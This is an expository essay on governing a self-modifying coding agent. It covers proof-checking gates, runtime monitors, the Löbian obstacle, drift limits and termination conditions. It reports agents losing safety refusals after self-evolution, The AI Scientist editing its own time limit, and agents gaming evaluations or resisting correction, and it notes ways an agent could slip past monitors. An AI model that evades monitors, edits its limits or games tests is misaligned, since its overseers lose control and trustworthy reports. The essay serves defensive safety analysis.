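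Some of the refused tools are harmless. Suppose the gate accepts a tool only if its code spells out the name of every file it opens, and none of those files is off limits. The gate would accept a tool that reads "settings.txt" but refuse one that builds a file name from a bug's number, even if it would only ever open bug reports, because the gate can't determine what the finished name will be. The agent could often fix this by having the tool call an approved function that opens files only in the bug-report folder, but somebody has to write and verify that function first.

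Suppose, for illustration, that the agent proposes 100 tools, 90 of them comply, and the gate can prove this for 60. It then rejects 30 compliant tools along with the 10 noncompliant ones. The losses grow when improvements build on each other. If the gate can prove compliance for two-thirds of compliant changes, a sequence of five compliant changes will pass in full only about 13% of the time, assuming the changes are independent. However, the number of compliant changes rejected depends heavily on the clause. None of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main gains, such as string replacement, obviously needed new access, so a gate that checked only what a tool can access might have passed them all.

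The company can also restrict the agent to kinds of code that are easier to prove things about. One such method is proof-carrying code, which Fred Schneider describes in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy, and a checker verifies the proof mechanically before the program runs. For some policies and programming languages, a compiler can produce the proof.

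With this method, the agent has to find the proof and the gate only has to check it. This weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, and so needs its own supervisor. A proof checker has a much narrower job, so it can be a short program that people inspect once.

### Computers with limited memory

Real computers are finite, which makes the halting problem solvable for them in principle. Once it has its input, a program with n bits of memory can be in at most 2^n states. If it runs for more than 2^n steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. But even one kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows about 10^2466 states. Practical tools group similar states instead of visiting each one, but they can still run out of time on ordinary software.

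A time limit helps more. If the company stops every tool after ten minutes, it can run a copy for ten minutes to find out whether the tool touches the log on a given input. Systems designed to always halt have the same advantage, but in both cases the company still can't try every input.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can in principle decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though in the worst case the calculation is too long to be practical. He argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn into. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 rules out a general method for this, because no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But an agent on a company server can't turn into every finite configuration, because it has only that server's memory, and the gate can examine each version when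 the agent proposes it.

Gumbau Mezquita's result about self-modification has a similar limit. He shows that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the system's next change. He infers that a lasting certificate is available only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That doesn't follow for a clause such as "never write to the log". If the machine gives the agent no way to write there, the clause will hold however the agent changes its own code. He treats such containment as a sacrifice, often of some generality, but a company that wants its bugs fixed can accept that. The preprint also looks plainly mistaken in claiming that first-order logic does not contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, since logicians normally state those axioms in first-order logic.

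### A machine that changes itself only after a proof

In the Gödel machine, every change to the software needs a proof. The machine that Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines* starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its designers also give it axioms. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what each action costs, how the environment may respond, what the initial code is, and what counts as success. A typical measure of success is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

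u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the machine's state, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at the current time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. E is the expected value.

The search program generates possible rewrites together with attempted proofs. It needs to prove that switching to the new code now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search, so the proof also establishes that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worth it. Once the program finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the search program. Sometimes the proof is easy. If a rewrite would double the speed of a subroutine, the machine only has to prove that the speed-up is worth the brief time the change takes, without working out its expected lifetime reward.

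Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and one obstacle is writing the axioms. They are short in Schmidhuber's example of a world where the best strategy is to keep pressing a lever. But for an agent that fixes bugs, someone would have to write axioms about which fixes its users will find useful.

The proof search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber proves that his search method takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest technique for finding a given kind of proof. But for a technique of l instructions, each chosen from a set of K, that factor can be around K^l. With 20 instructions and a set of 50, the factor is about 10^34. At 10^18 steps a second, the search could take 300 million years even if the technique needed only one step.

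Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. This follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which holds that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. The Darwin Gödel Machine is evidence against him, since it found large improvements by testing changes that nobody had proved useful.

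The bigger problem for a charter is that a Gödel machine proves only that a change raises its expected reward, which doesn't show that the change complies. If its axioms gave the audit log no value, and it could prove that deleting the log to free up memory would raise its expected reward, it would delete the log. A charter gate requires a proof that every clause will still hold after the change. That is often easier to prove because it doesn't require predicting future rewards, but Löb's theorem is a further obstacle when the proof is about a successor that itself relies on proofs.

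### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor doesn't need to predict what a program will do. It checks the program as it runs and stops it just before a forbidden step. It can therefore enforce "never write to the log" on a tool whose behaviour no checker could predict, as long as the tool can't interfere with the monitor.

Schneider worked out which policies a monitor of this kind can enforce. The monitor can observe the steps taken so far, but not future steps or alternative runs. It can therefore enforce a policy only if each run can be judged by itself, every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can make up for a violation. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A requirement that something good eventually happens is a liveness property. A monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program,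 because the unfinished run might still have complied.

Schneider illustrates this with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still choose to do nothing. Similarly, if a clause required the coding agent to restore any test it disables, a monitor could block all other work until the agent restored the test, but the test would stay disabled if the agent stopped working.

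A deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. If the agent must restore the test within 20 steps, the monitor can halt it before step 21. The agent has then technically complied with the clause, though the test is still disabled. Halting the agent doesn't achieve even technical compliance with a ten-minute deadline, because the clock keeps running. A monitor that can take actions such as restoring the test can enforce more, but the company has to trust it with more power.

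Rules about information are even harder. Suppose the charter says that the agent's tools must not depend on the evaluator's hidden answers. A monitor may see a tool produce the right answer, but it can't see what the tool would have produced if the hidden answer had been different. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that the agent must never open the answer file. As Schneider warns, stricter policies can rule out acceptable runs, and a policy that permits no runs satisfies every safety property.

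### Rules about sequences of actions

Schneider's simplest example is a rule that lets a program read files and send messages, but not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the program has read a file yet.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that most of the violations companies worry about are sequences like this, such as a database read followed by an email to an outsider. They represent each policy as a function π(A, P, s*, Σ), which gives the probability that the agent's next action would violate the policy. A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken in the current task, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record that covers all the company's agents. The monitor then combines the policies into one score:

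v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each give a probability of 0.05, the combined score is 0.40, so the monitor might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula also gives the true probability of a violation only if the policies' risks are independent and the individual probabilities are accurate. In the working system they describe, the numbers are so far only severity ratings. They report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company developing the system.

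The coding agent's charter could use a rule of this kind. It might allow the agent to read the evaluator's answers to diagnose a failed run, and to edit its tools, but not to edit its tools after reading the answers. The monitor would have to keep a record of the reading overnight, because the agent's notes could carry the answers into the next day. The rule therefore belongs in Σ, since P covers only one task. The company would also need a way to lift the ban, such as replacing the test questions. Otherwise, a single reading would permanently end self-modification.

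Restricting access can enforce some rules that depend on earlier steps, although Kaptein and colleagues claim it never can. For example, an agent with no access to email can't email anyone after reading a database. But the restriction also blocks harmless emails, a drawback it shares with a checker that refuses whatever it can't prove compliant.

Self-modification also makes monitoring harder. An agent that writes its own function for sending email no longer needs the email tool that the monitor watches. At the start of each task, the proposed system compares a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's definition with the registered version. This can catch changes the agent made between tasks, but not code it writes and runs during one. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, rather than prove, that the monitor sees every action. They also assume that current agents don't plan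 their actions to stay under the monitor's thresholds, an assumption they call fragile.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the formal version of a clause. Schneider's rule against sending after reading has its intended meaning only if the formal term "Send" includes every way of sending a message, and some of these may be deep in the system. In a self-modifying agent, the definition can quickly go out of date because a new tool may add another way to send, so the company has to check the definition again after every accepted change.

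A proof also depends on a model of the world. If the company proves that a tool can't write to the log, the proof assumes that the file system works as the axioms describe. An update to the file system could make that assumption false even if no one changes the tool.

Rice's theorem is not the main difficulty for the learned weights of a language model, because a model that reads a limited number of tokens (the pieces of text it works with) and then produces one more always finishes, and its possible inputs are finite. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to test. A proof would have to work from the weights themselves, which nobody can read. Even a perfect method for finding proofs would need the clause to be stated formally. A company can state formally that an answer never exceeds 500 tokens, but it has no formal statement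 of "the code must be easy to maintain".

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro nevertheless argue, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their case depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. People could let a powerful AI system they don't trust write both the software and the proof, then run only software whose proof passes a simple checker. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that AI tools will be able to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

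*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general scheme that requires a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification within that model. The certificate can set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

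These proposals need a proof for one system at a time, not a checker that works for every program, so the arguments of Alfonseca and colleagues and of Gumbau Mezquita do little to weaken them. The proposals are more vulnerable in their reliance on a model of the world. To prove that no tool can reach the payroll database, the company needs a model of files, permissions and network connections. This seems realistic, since CSER counts the verification of an operating system among the successes of formal methods. To prove that no bug fix will ever harm a customer, the company would need a model of its customers and everything they do with the software. It will have to rely on tests and human judgement for that clause.

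## Whether limits carry over to later versions

A gate approves one change at a time, and each approved change alters the agent that will propose the next one. When the coding agent proposes change 31, it is working from prompts and tools that its earlier versions wrote, which may still include a bad edit approved at change 5. The five clauses can bind this version if something outside the agent applies them each time, or if each version ensures that the next one follows them. The second method is difficult even for an ideal reasoner.

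### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a formal theory T that the action is safe. T is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for arithmetic. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. In a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that in general the agent can't approve this change, even though it ought to be the easiest one to approve because the standard of proof stays the same. They called this the Löbian obstacle.

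An agent "tiles" if it builds successors like itself, which build successors in turn. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, trust along such a chain means being able to prove that whatever the later agents conclude will be true. The first agent can't get there by checking the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will face situations that haven't come up yet. It needs a general argument:

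1. If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. The problem is step 2, which the agent has to prove within T. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. T can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. To get step 2 for a particular action, the agent would have to prove directly that the action is safe, which brings back the one-by-one checking.

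The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the result that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", and add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove S. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the new axiom causes a contradiction only if T proves S. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves S.

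A rule that requires proof of safety rejects some harmless changes, but the Löbian obstacle makes it reject even an exact copy of the agent. The obstacle also prevents the agent from showing that it will be safe if it leaves itself running until tomorrow.

One partial remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Call the base theory T0. Let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 make the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T2 can approve a successor that reasons in T1, which can approve one that reasons in T0, but that last agent can't approve a successor this way. This limit is a serious defect for a system meant to improve itself indefinitely. It would hardly matter for the coding agent, because Clause 5 stops that agent after 50 changes, so starting with T50 would be enough.

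Researchers have looked for ways to avoid the countdown. One is a logic that lets every version trust the next one completely, but then each version can leave a task to its successor, and the task never gets done. Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned research notes, derives for one such scheme that an agent's error in predicting its later choices adds to the final error without growing. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked on the wider problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they aimed to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent.

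For a company with a charter, the simplest remedy is a fixed proof checker outside the agent that examines every version's changes. No version then has to prove that T is sound, because people decide once to rely on T, and the checker treats version 31 exactly as it treated version 1. The obstacle returns only if the agent may replace the checker with one it wrote, which clause 2 can forbid. The checker's logic never improves unless people improve it, but that seems acceptable for an agent that fixes bugs.

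### Agents that judge the future by their present goals

A successor could also keep to its predecessor's limits because the predecessor had a reason to build it that way. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, since a future version with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this holds.

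In their model, the agent chooses an action in the world at every step, along with either its next policy (the rule by which it picks actions) or its next utility function (which scores each situation from 0 to 1). Nothing restricts the modifications it can make. It values the future as a discounted sum of scores, in which a score k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. The three agents they compare differ only in how they calculate that sum.

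| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later choices to follow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either its present or its later policy | Rewrites its goals |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The policy it will have then | Goes on serving its original goals |

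Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent expects to average 0.5 a step by playing properly, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it replaces its utility function, its later self will play carelessly and earn perhaps 0.1 a step as measured by the original function.

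The hedonistic agent scores the switch with the new function, gets 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and switches. The realistic agent scores the careless play that would follow with the old function, gets 1, and declines. The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep playing as before even if it modifies itself, so it scores both options at 5 and could switch by accident.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function, in all the situations the agent actually reaches. Bill Hibbard proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes.

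The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that the agent chooses perfectly, knows what each modification will do to it, and has beliefs about the world that don't depend on which modifications it has made. It leaves open whether the agent will tamper with its inputs, for instance by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

Trained language models don't fit this description well. Nobody can identify a separate utility function inside one, and a model can't predict exactly how a new line in its prompt will affect it. When the coding agent saves a note about a bug, it is probably closest to the ignorant agent, because it writes the note to help with that kind of bug and doesn't predict what else the note will change.

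The loop around the Darwin Gödel Machine looks more like the realistic agent because it tested every generation on the same benchmark, but this protects only what the benchmark measures.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't guarantee that the charter survives. A realistic agent preserves its goals, so it keeps the charter only if the charter is among them. If the designers got the goals wrong, the agent preserves the mistake and, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, resists correction. A realistic agent that is supposed to learn its goals from people may even prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning.

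### Fifty changes of two points each

An outside gate avoids these problems, but it has to compare each new version with the right baseline. Clause 4's limit of 2 points per change can add up to 100 points over 50 changes. Suppose the approved agent solves 30 of the evaluator's 60 tasks, and each night's change makes it fail one more. Each change lowers the score by about 1.7 points, so it passes. After 30 nights the agent solves none of the tasks, even though every change complied with clause 4.

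There is no good reason to expect the changes to push the score up or down at random. An agent that keeps the changes that raise its score is pushing in one direction, and whatever tends to accompany a higher score will move with it. If the changes were random, the total would usually be much smaller, around 14 points for 50 steps of 2 points each.

The gate should therefore measure drift from the version that the operators approved. The FDA similarly requires makers to compare a new device with the older device as it stood before any planned changes. For agents, Tallam recommends recording a profile of the approved agent's behaviour, comparing later versions with it regularly, and raising an alert when the cumulative difference grows too large.

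A single score is not a sufficient profile because it doesn't show which tasks the agent solves. Each night the agent could stop solving one task and start solving another, and after 30 nights it would solve 30 different tasks with no change in its score. Counting the tasks on which the new version's result differs from the approved version's would expose this.

Noise is a more awkward problem. If each attempt at a task has about a 50% chance of success, the difference between two versions' scores on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points with one attempt per task. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 5,000 attempts per version, or 83 per task. The company can measure the approved version thoroughly once, but it has to pay to test the new version every night. A cheaper suite of tasks whose results vary less between attempts would help, and so would a looser limit that the company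 can measure.

Measuring from the approved version also makes the limit restrict improvement much more. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding score rose from 20% to 50%, which would have broken a cumulative limit of 2 points almost at once. The company could set only a floor for the coding score and apply a two-sided limit to behaviour that has no reason to change, such as how often the agent asks for new permissions or disables a test. The operators could approve a new baseline from time to time, but they should keep the first one as well, or their approvals could add up to the same slow drift.

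### Restoring an old self-description

If the gate detects too much drift, the natural response is to undo the changes. Tallam ran a small experiment to test whether undoing the visible changes is enough. The agent started with a self-description containing instructions to be careful, ask questions and admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with instructions to give quick, decisive answers with few caveats. After the agent had built up memories under the new description, Tallam restored the old one.

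OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answered five workplace problems, such as whether to release a security patch when the data on it are incomplete. A larger model, GPT-4.1, rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives its ratings for how strongly the answers showed the quick, decisive style and how well they matched the self-description active at the time.

| Condition | Decisive style | Match with active description |
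|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description removed only part of the shift. The share that remained was (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, or about two-thirds.

This is thin evidence, since the figure comes from five tasks and one small model, which OpenAI released in April 2025. An agent that still hurries after its original description is restored may just be following requests stored in its memory. While it was building up those memories, users repeatedly told it that they valued speed, and one asked it to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. To test whether the edited description contributed anything, Tallam would have needed a fifth condition in which the agent heard the same users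 under its original description.

To deal with the stored requests, a follow-up pilot used 50 neutral questions and answers about software as the memory. It tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, with three runs of each, and replaced the judge with a numerical measure of how much two texts differ in meaning. By that measure, about 78% of the shift remained for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

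But the edited description without memory moved the answers about as far from the originals (0.153 for GPT-4o mini and 0.130 for Claude Haiku 4.5) as the restored description with memory did (0.149 and 0.145). Tallam concedes that any change to a model's input might move its answers by this much. The pilot also had no second run of the unchanged agent to show how much its answers vary when the input stays the same.

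When the company goes back to version 11, it should restore that version's notes and other memory along with its prompts and tools. This takes little effort and is worth doing whether the true figure is 0.68 or 0.1.

### Losing safeguards while getting better at a task

Tallam changed the agent's description by hand. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed while trying to improve at ordinary work. It covered changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which an agent calls its models and combines their answers).

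The memory experiment is the closest to the nightly coding agent. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba, worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarized its experience as written strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of the requests in a test set of harmful coding tasks and successfully carried out 0.6%. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4%, successfully carried out 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining 25%.

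The company's evaluator would probably have missed this, because it measures how well the agent fixes bugs, and the agent had only been learning to fix bugs. Shao and colleagues did not test the agent with an equally long but irrelevant text in its input, so some of the fall may come from filling the input with coding material of any kind.

Workflow changes had a similar effect. After an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving Qwen2.5-72B's workflow for programming problems, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The resulting workflow generated three answers and picked one, so a reviewer who read the edit would have had little reason to reject it. However, the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which for a harmful request could be more harmful.

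Shao and colleagues tested models that had updated their own weights by training on tasks they generated themselves. Safety scores fell for all of them, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers checked two of the models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that the decline was gradual.

Memory could fail suddenly instead. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily until about round 60 of 100. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. A check every 20 rounds could have missed the new habit for most of that interval. A cumulative limit suits the slow decline in weights, but memory needs a test every night.

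The tool results are alarming but are weaker evidence of drift. Across eight models and 25 test cases, agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time when they created a tool for a harmless task and then reused it, or should have reused it more carefully, where security mattered. Shao and colleagues had no earlier version to compare these agents with, so the figure shows that models often wrote or applied tools insecurely, but not that self-modification made them worse. In a separate test, agents had to decide whether to adopt outside code containing hidden malicious parts. The best model refused 7.3% of the time, and 69% of the time when the researchers explicitly told it to assess the code's safety first.

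Their other fixes recovered less. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%. A similar reminder in the workflow's selection step raised them from 5.6% to 13.1%. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its score from 59.5% to 62.75%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may hold up better or worse. The experiments still give the company good reason to test for more than coding skill. Clause 4 might become:

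4. The gate compares every new version, including its memory, with the version that the operators last approved. The coding score may not fall more than 2 points below that version's score. On a separate set of tests for refusals, requests for access and disabled tests, the total difference may not exceed 2 points.

The agent should not see the separate tests or its scores on them, since it could then start improving at those tests in particular. The company also has to run enough of them to distinguish a 2-point difference from chance.

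### When correction stops working

Comparing behaviour can miss a change in how the agent responds to correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that how a self-modifying system responds to correction matters more than its behaviour. They call a system teachable if it can still take in corrections, new constraints and new goals after any sequence of the changes it is allowed to make.

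Their argument starts from the fact that tests measure what the system does now. A self-modifying system may also be able to change which concepts it can represent, how strongly feedback affects it, and which further edits it accepts. Any of these changes can improve its performance while weakening its response to correction, even if the system has nothing like a motive to resist. For example, a system might gradually give more weight to task reward and less to human feedback. It would keep improving at its job and still run its update procedure when corrected, but each correction would change it less.

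Wang and colleagues apply this to constitutions, the written principles on which some companies train their models. A self-modifying system might follow its constitution on every familiar test even if the principles no longer carried over to new situations or its operators could no longer get it to accept an amendment. A charter in the agent's instructions has the same weakness, because the agent may follow the clauses it knows but fail to adopt a new one.

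The evidence so far is slight. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a small classifier on synthetic data, one to a fixed budget and the other to more than twice that budget. Their accuracy hardly differed (0.917 and 0.915). Both then received the same corrective training, which improved accuracy on new correction data by 0.0050 for the first and 0.0044 for the second. The second improvement was 12% smaller, but the spread on each figure was more than 0.003, several times the difference between them. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a toy example, and neither classifier modified its own learning procedure, so it illustrates the idea without testing it on a self-modifying system.

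The best reply is that operators can reload the version they approved instead of teaching the one that has gone wrong. The coding agent's later changes to its prompts and tools don't affect how well the stored version responds to correction. The agent's weights are also frozen, so it can't change how it learns by altering them. On this view, the company needs a safe copy and a gate that the agent can't edit, but it doesn't need a theory of teachability.

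This is a strong reply for an agent that changes only its harness, and Wang and colleagues partly agree with it. They accept that outside controls are necessary, and the gate they propose works only if the agent can't rewrite it. But reloading throws away every improvement since the approved version. It also helps only after someone notices that correction is failing, which ordinary tests may not show. A frozen model can also become harder to correct if its notes and prompts pile up until a new instruction is one line among hundreds.

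Wang and colleagues propose testing for the problem by giving an agent a fixed correction and measuring how much its behavior changes. The company could tell both the approved agent and the current one never to disable a test without opening a ticket, then give each the same 20 tasks in which disabling a test is tempting. If the approved agent complies in 18 and the current one in 11, the later version has become harder to correct, even if their coding scores are equal. The tasks should differ from any example in the instruction, because an agent can learn to apply a correction only to cases like the example. The company also needs a new correction each time, because the agent may still have the old one in its notes.

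## How termination conditions are written and how they fail

The company has to stop the current version of the coding agent before it can reload an approved one. A complete termination condition has four parts: the quantity tested, the person or program that measures it, the threshold, and what must stop. In Clause 5, the limits of 50 changes and $10,000 each include a quantity and a threshold, but the third condition, the end of improvement, has no usable definition. The clause leaves out who or what measures all three conditions and what must stop when one is met.

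Even a time limit given in hours can be ambiguous if it doesn't say whether pauses count. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a research agent 12 hours to draft a paper, excluding time it spent paused by usage limits. One draft took 18 hours in total, but more than six of those were pauses, so it finished 17 minutes within the limit. Excluding pauses was sensible for research, but a security team that expects an agent to be off by evening needs to know that the limit doesn't include them.

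### Six kinds of condition

The table lists six kinds of termination condition, how the coding agent could affect each measurement (deliberately or not), and what happens by default if the measurement fails.

| Condition | Example | How the agent could affect the measurement | If the measurement fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 50 changes or $10,000 | Packing more work into each change | It keeps running |
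| Goal reached | No open bugs | Marking bugs as fixed | It keeps running |
| Improvement ended | Score rises by less than 1 point | Gaining points on the tests without getting better at the job | It keeps running |
| Capability threshold | Solves tasks that take an expert 16 hours | Failing tests on purpose | It keeps running |
| Drift threshold | More than 2 points from the approved version | Behaving differently during tests | It keeps running |
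| Expiring permission | Lapses after a week unless an operator renews it | Giving the operator a misleading report | It stops |

Only the expiring permission stops the agent by default. The company can get the same effect from the other five conditions by treating a missing measurement as a reason to stop. But the agent would then also stop whenever the evaluator crashed, and after a few nights of lost work somebody would probably suggest dropping the rule. An expiring permission limits the agent only if someone actually decides whether to renew it. If a script renews it every Monday, the agent can keep running indefinitely.

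Conditions about goals depend on who defines success. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a framework for limiting what agents consume, gives each success criterion a weight and counts a job as done when the weights of the criteria it meets add up to a threshold. Suppose passing the tests has a weight of 0.5, documentation 0.3 and human review 0.2, with a threshold of 0.8. A bug fix that passes the tests and is documented then counts as done even if nobody has reviewed it. If review is essential, the charter has to require it separately.

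A drift threshold can work as a termination condition as well as a gate. If the only consequence of exceeding the threshold is that the change is rejected, the agent can submit a variation the next night. If the test wrongly passes 5% of such changes, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 gets through, assuming the errors are independent. Stopping self-modification after three rejections would cut that chance to about 14%.

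### Detecting the end of improvement

Suppose the company defines the end of improvement as a gain of less than 1 point from one version to the next. It enlarges the evaluator to 89 tasks and has each version attempt every task five times. That makes 445 trials, of which the agent completes 87%. If the trials are independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard error of one score is

√(0.87 × 0.13 / 445) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points.

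The gain is the difference between two scores, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single score, or about 2.3 points, which is more than twice the gain the company is trying to detect.

When a change improves the agent by 2 points, the measured gain will still fall below 1 point about a third of the time, ending the run, and a change that does nothing will measure above 1 point about as often, letting the run continue. An agent that gained 2 points every night would have about a 14% chance of getting through five nights, even if the company measured both versions afresh each time.

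The noise may be somewhat smaller than this, because agents solve some tasks every time and others never. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. But if the coding agent always solved 74% of its tasks and had an even chance on the others, the standard error of the difference would still be 1.7 points.

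Looking for a new record score doesn't solve the problem. If an agent's ability never changed and the company measured it 50 times, the best score would still be about 3.6 points above the agent's true level on average. Someone who saw only the record scores could easily mistake their rise for progress.

Running more trials would help, but the company would need about 9,000 per version to bring the standard error of the difference down to half a point. It is cheaper to compare versions ten changes apart and stop if the score has risen by less than 5 points. An agent that gained 1 point per change would then have about a 1% chance of stopping by mistake, and one that gained nothing would have about the same chance of continuing. But the company would pay for ten changes before finding out whether they had helped. An agent at 87% has only 13 points left to gain, so the company would soon need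 harder tasks.

### Stopping by step N and stopping when finished

A program outside the agent can enforce "stop by step 1,000" without analyzing the agent's work, by counting steps and halting the agent before step 1,001. It can't enforce "stop when finished" this way, because that is a liveness property, and an agent that hasn't finished by step 1,000 might still finish at the next step.

Ye and Tan describe a multi-agent research system from late 2025 in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, which cost $47,000. The system had no stop conditions, and at any point the agents might have been about to finish. If the spending was steady, a $10,000 limit would have ended the loop on the third day. A charter can still let an agent stop when it finishes, as long as it also requires the agent to stop at a fixed limit.

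A termination limit must count units whose size the agent can't increase. Unless other limits prevent it, a single change might rewrite the whole harness, and a single step might start a program that runs for a week.

The agent also shouldn't control the counter or the limit, because a limit doesn't constrain a system that can edit it. An early example is *The AI Scientist* (2024), a system from the company Sakana AI that writes and runs machine-learning experiments. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that in one case it changed the limit from two hours to four. It may not have been trying to evade anything, since its job was to edit experiment code, the limit seems to have been in that code, and the released prompts didn't prohibit changing it.

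In *CodeScientist* (2025), a similar research system, the container that runs the experiments enforces the time limit. After 7,200 seconds, it ends the run and returns whatever files the experiment last saved. But this limit applies to each round of debugging, so total running time also depends on how many rounds the system allows.

An agent can also extend its deadline by mistake. Fujimura's research agent kept its own record of the deadline, which moved later whenever a usage limit had paused the work. In three of five runs, after the software had automatically condensed the agent's conversation, the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. In one run it noticed and withdrew the extension. The extensions did not affect the results, because every draft arrived at least 17 minutes early and Fujimura used the times recorded by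 a separate managing agent.

### Budgets for agents that delegate

Budgets become harder to enforce when an agent hands work to other agents. Ye and Tan's framework gives each agent a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, skills, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and termination conditions. The contract ends if the agent uses up any resource, runs out of time, hits an unrecoverable error or receives a cancellation signal. An agent can give its helpers contracts, but the helpers' budgets can't add up to more than its own. Each agent's prompts include its remaining budget, and an outside monitor checks consumption after every action.

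In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem, compared with no token limit and up to six rounds without it. Average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the variance was 525 times lower. The pair solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. That difference isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

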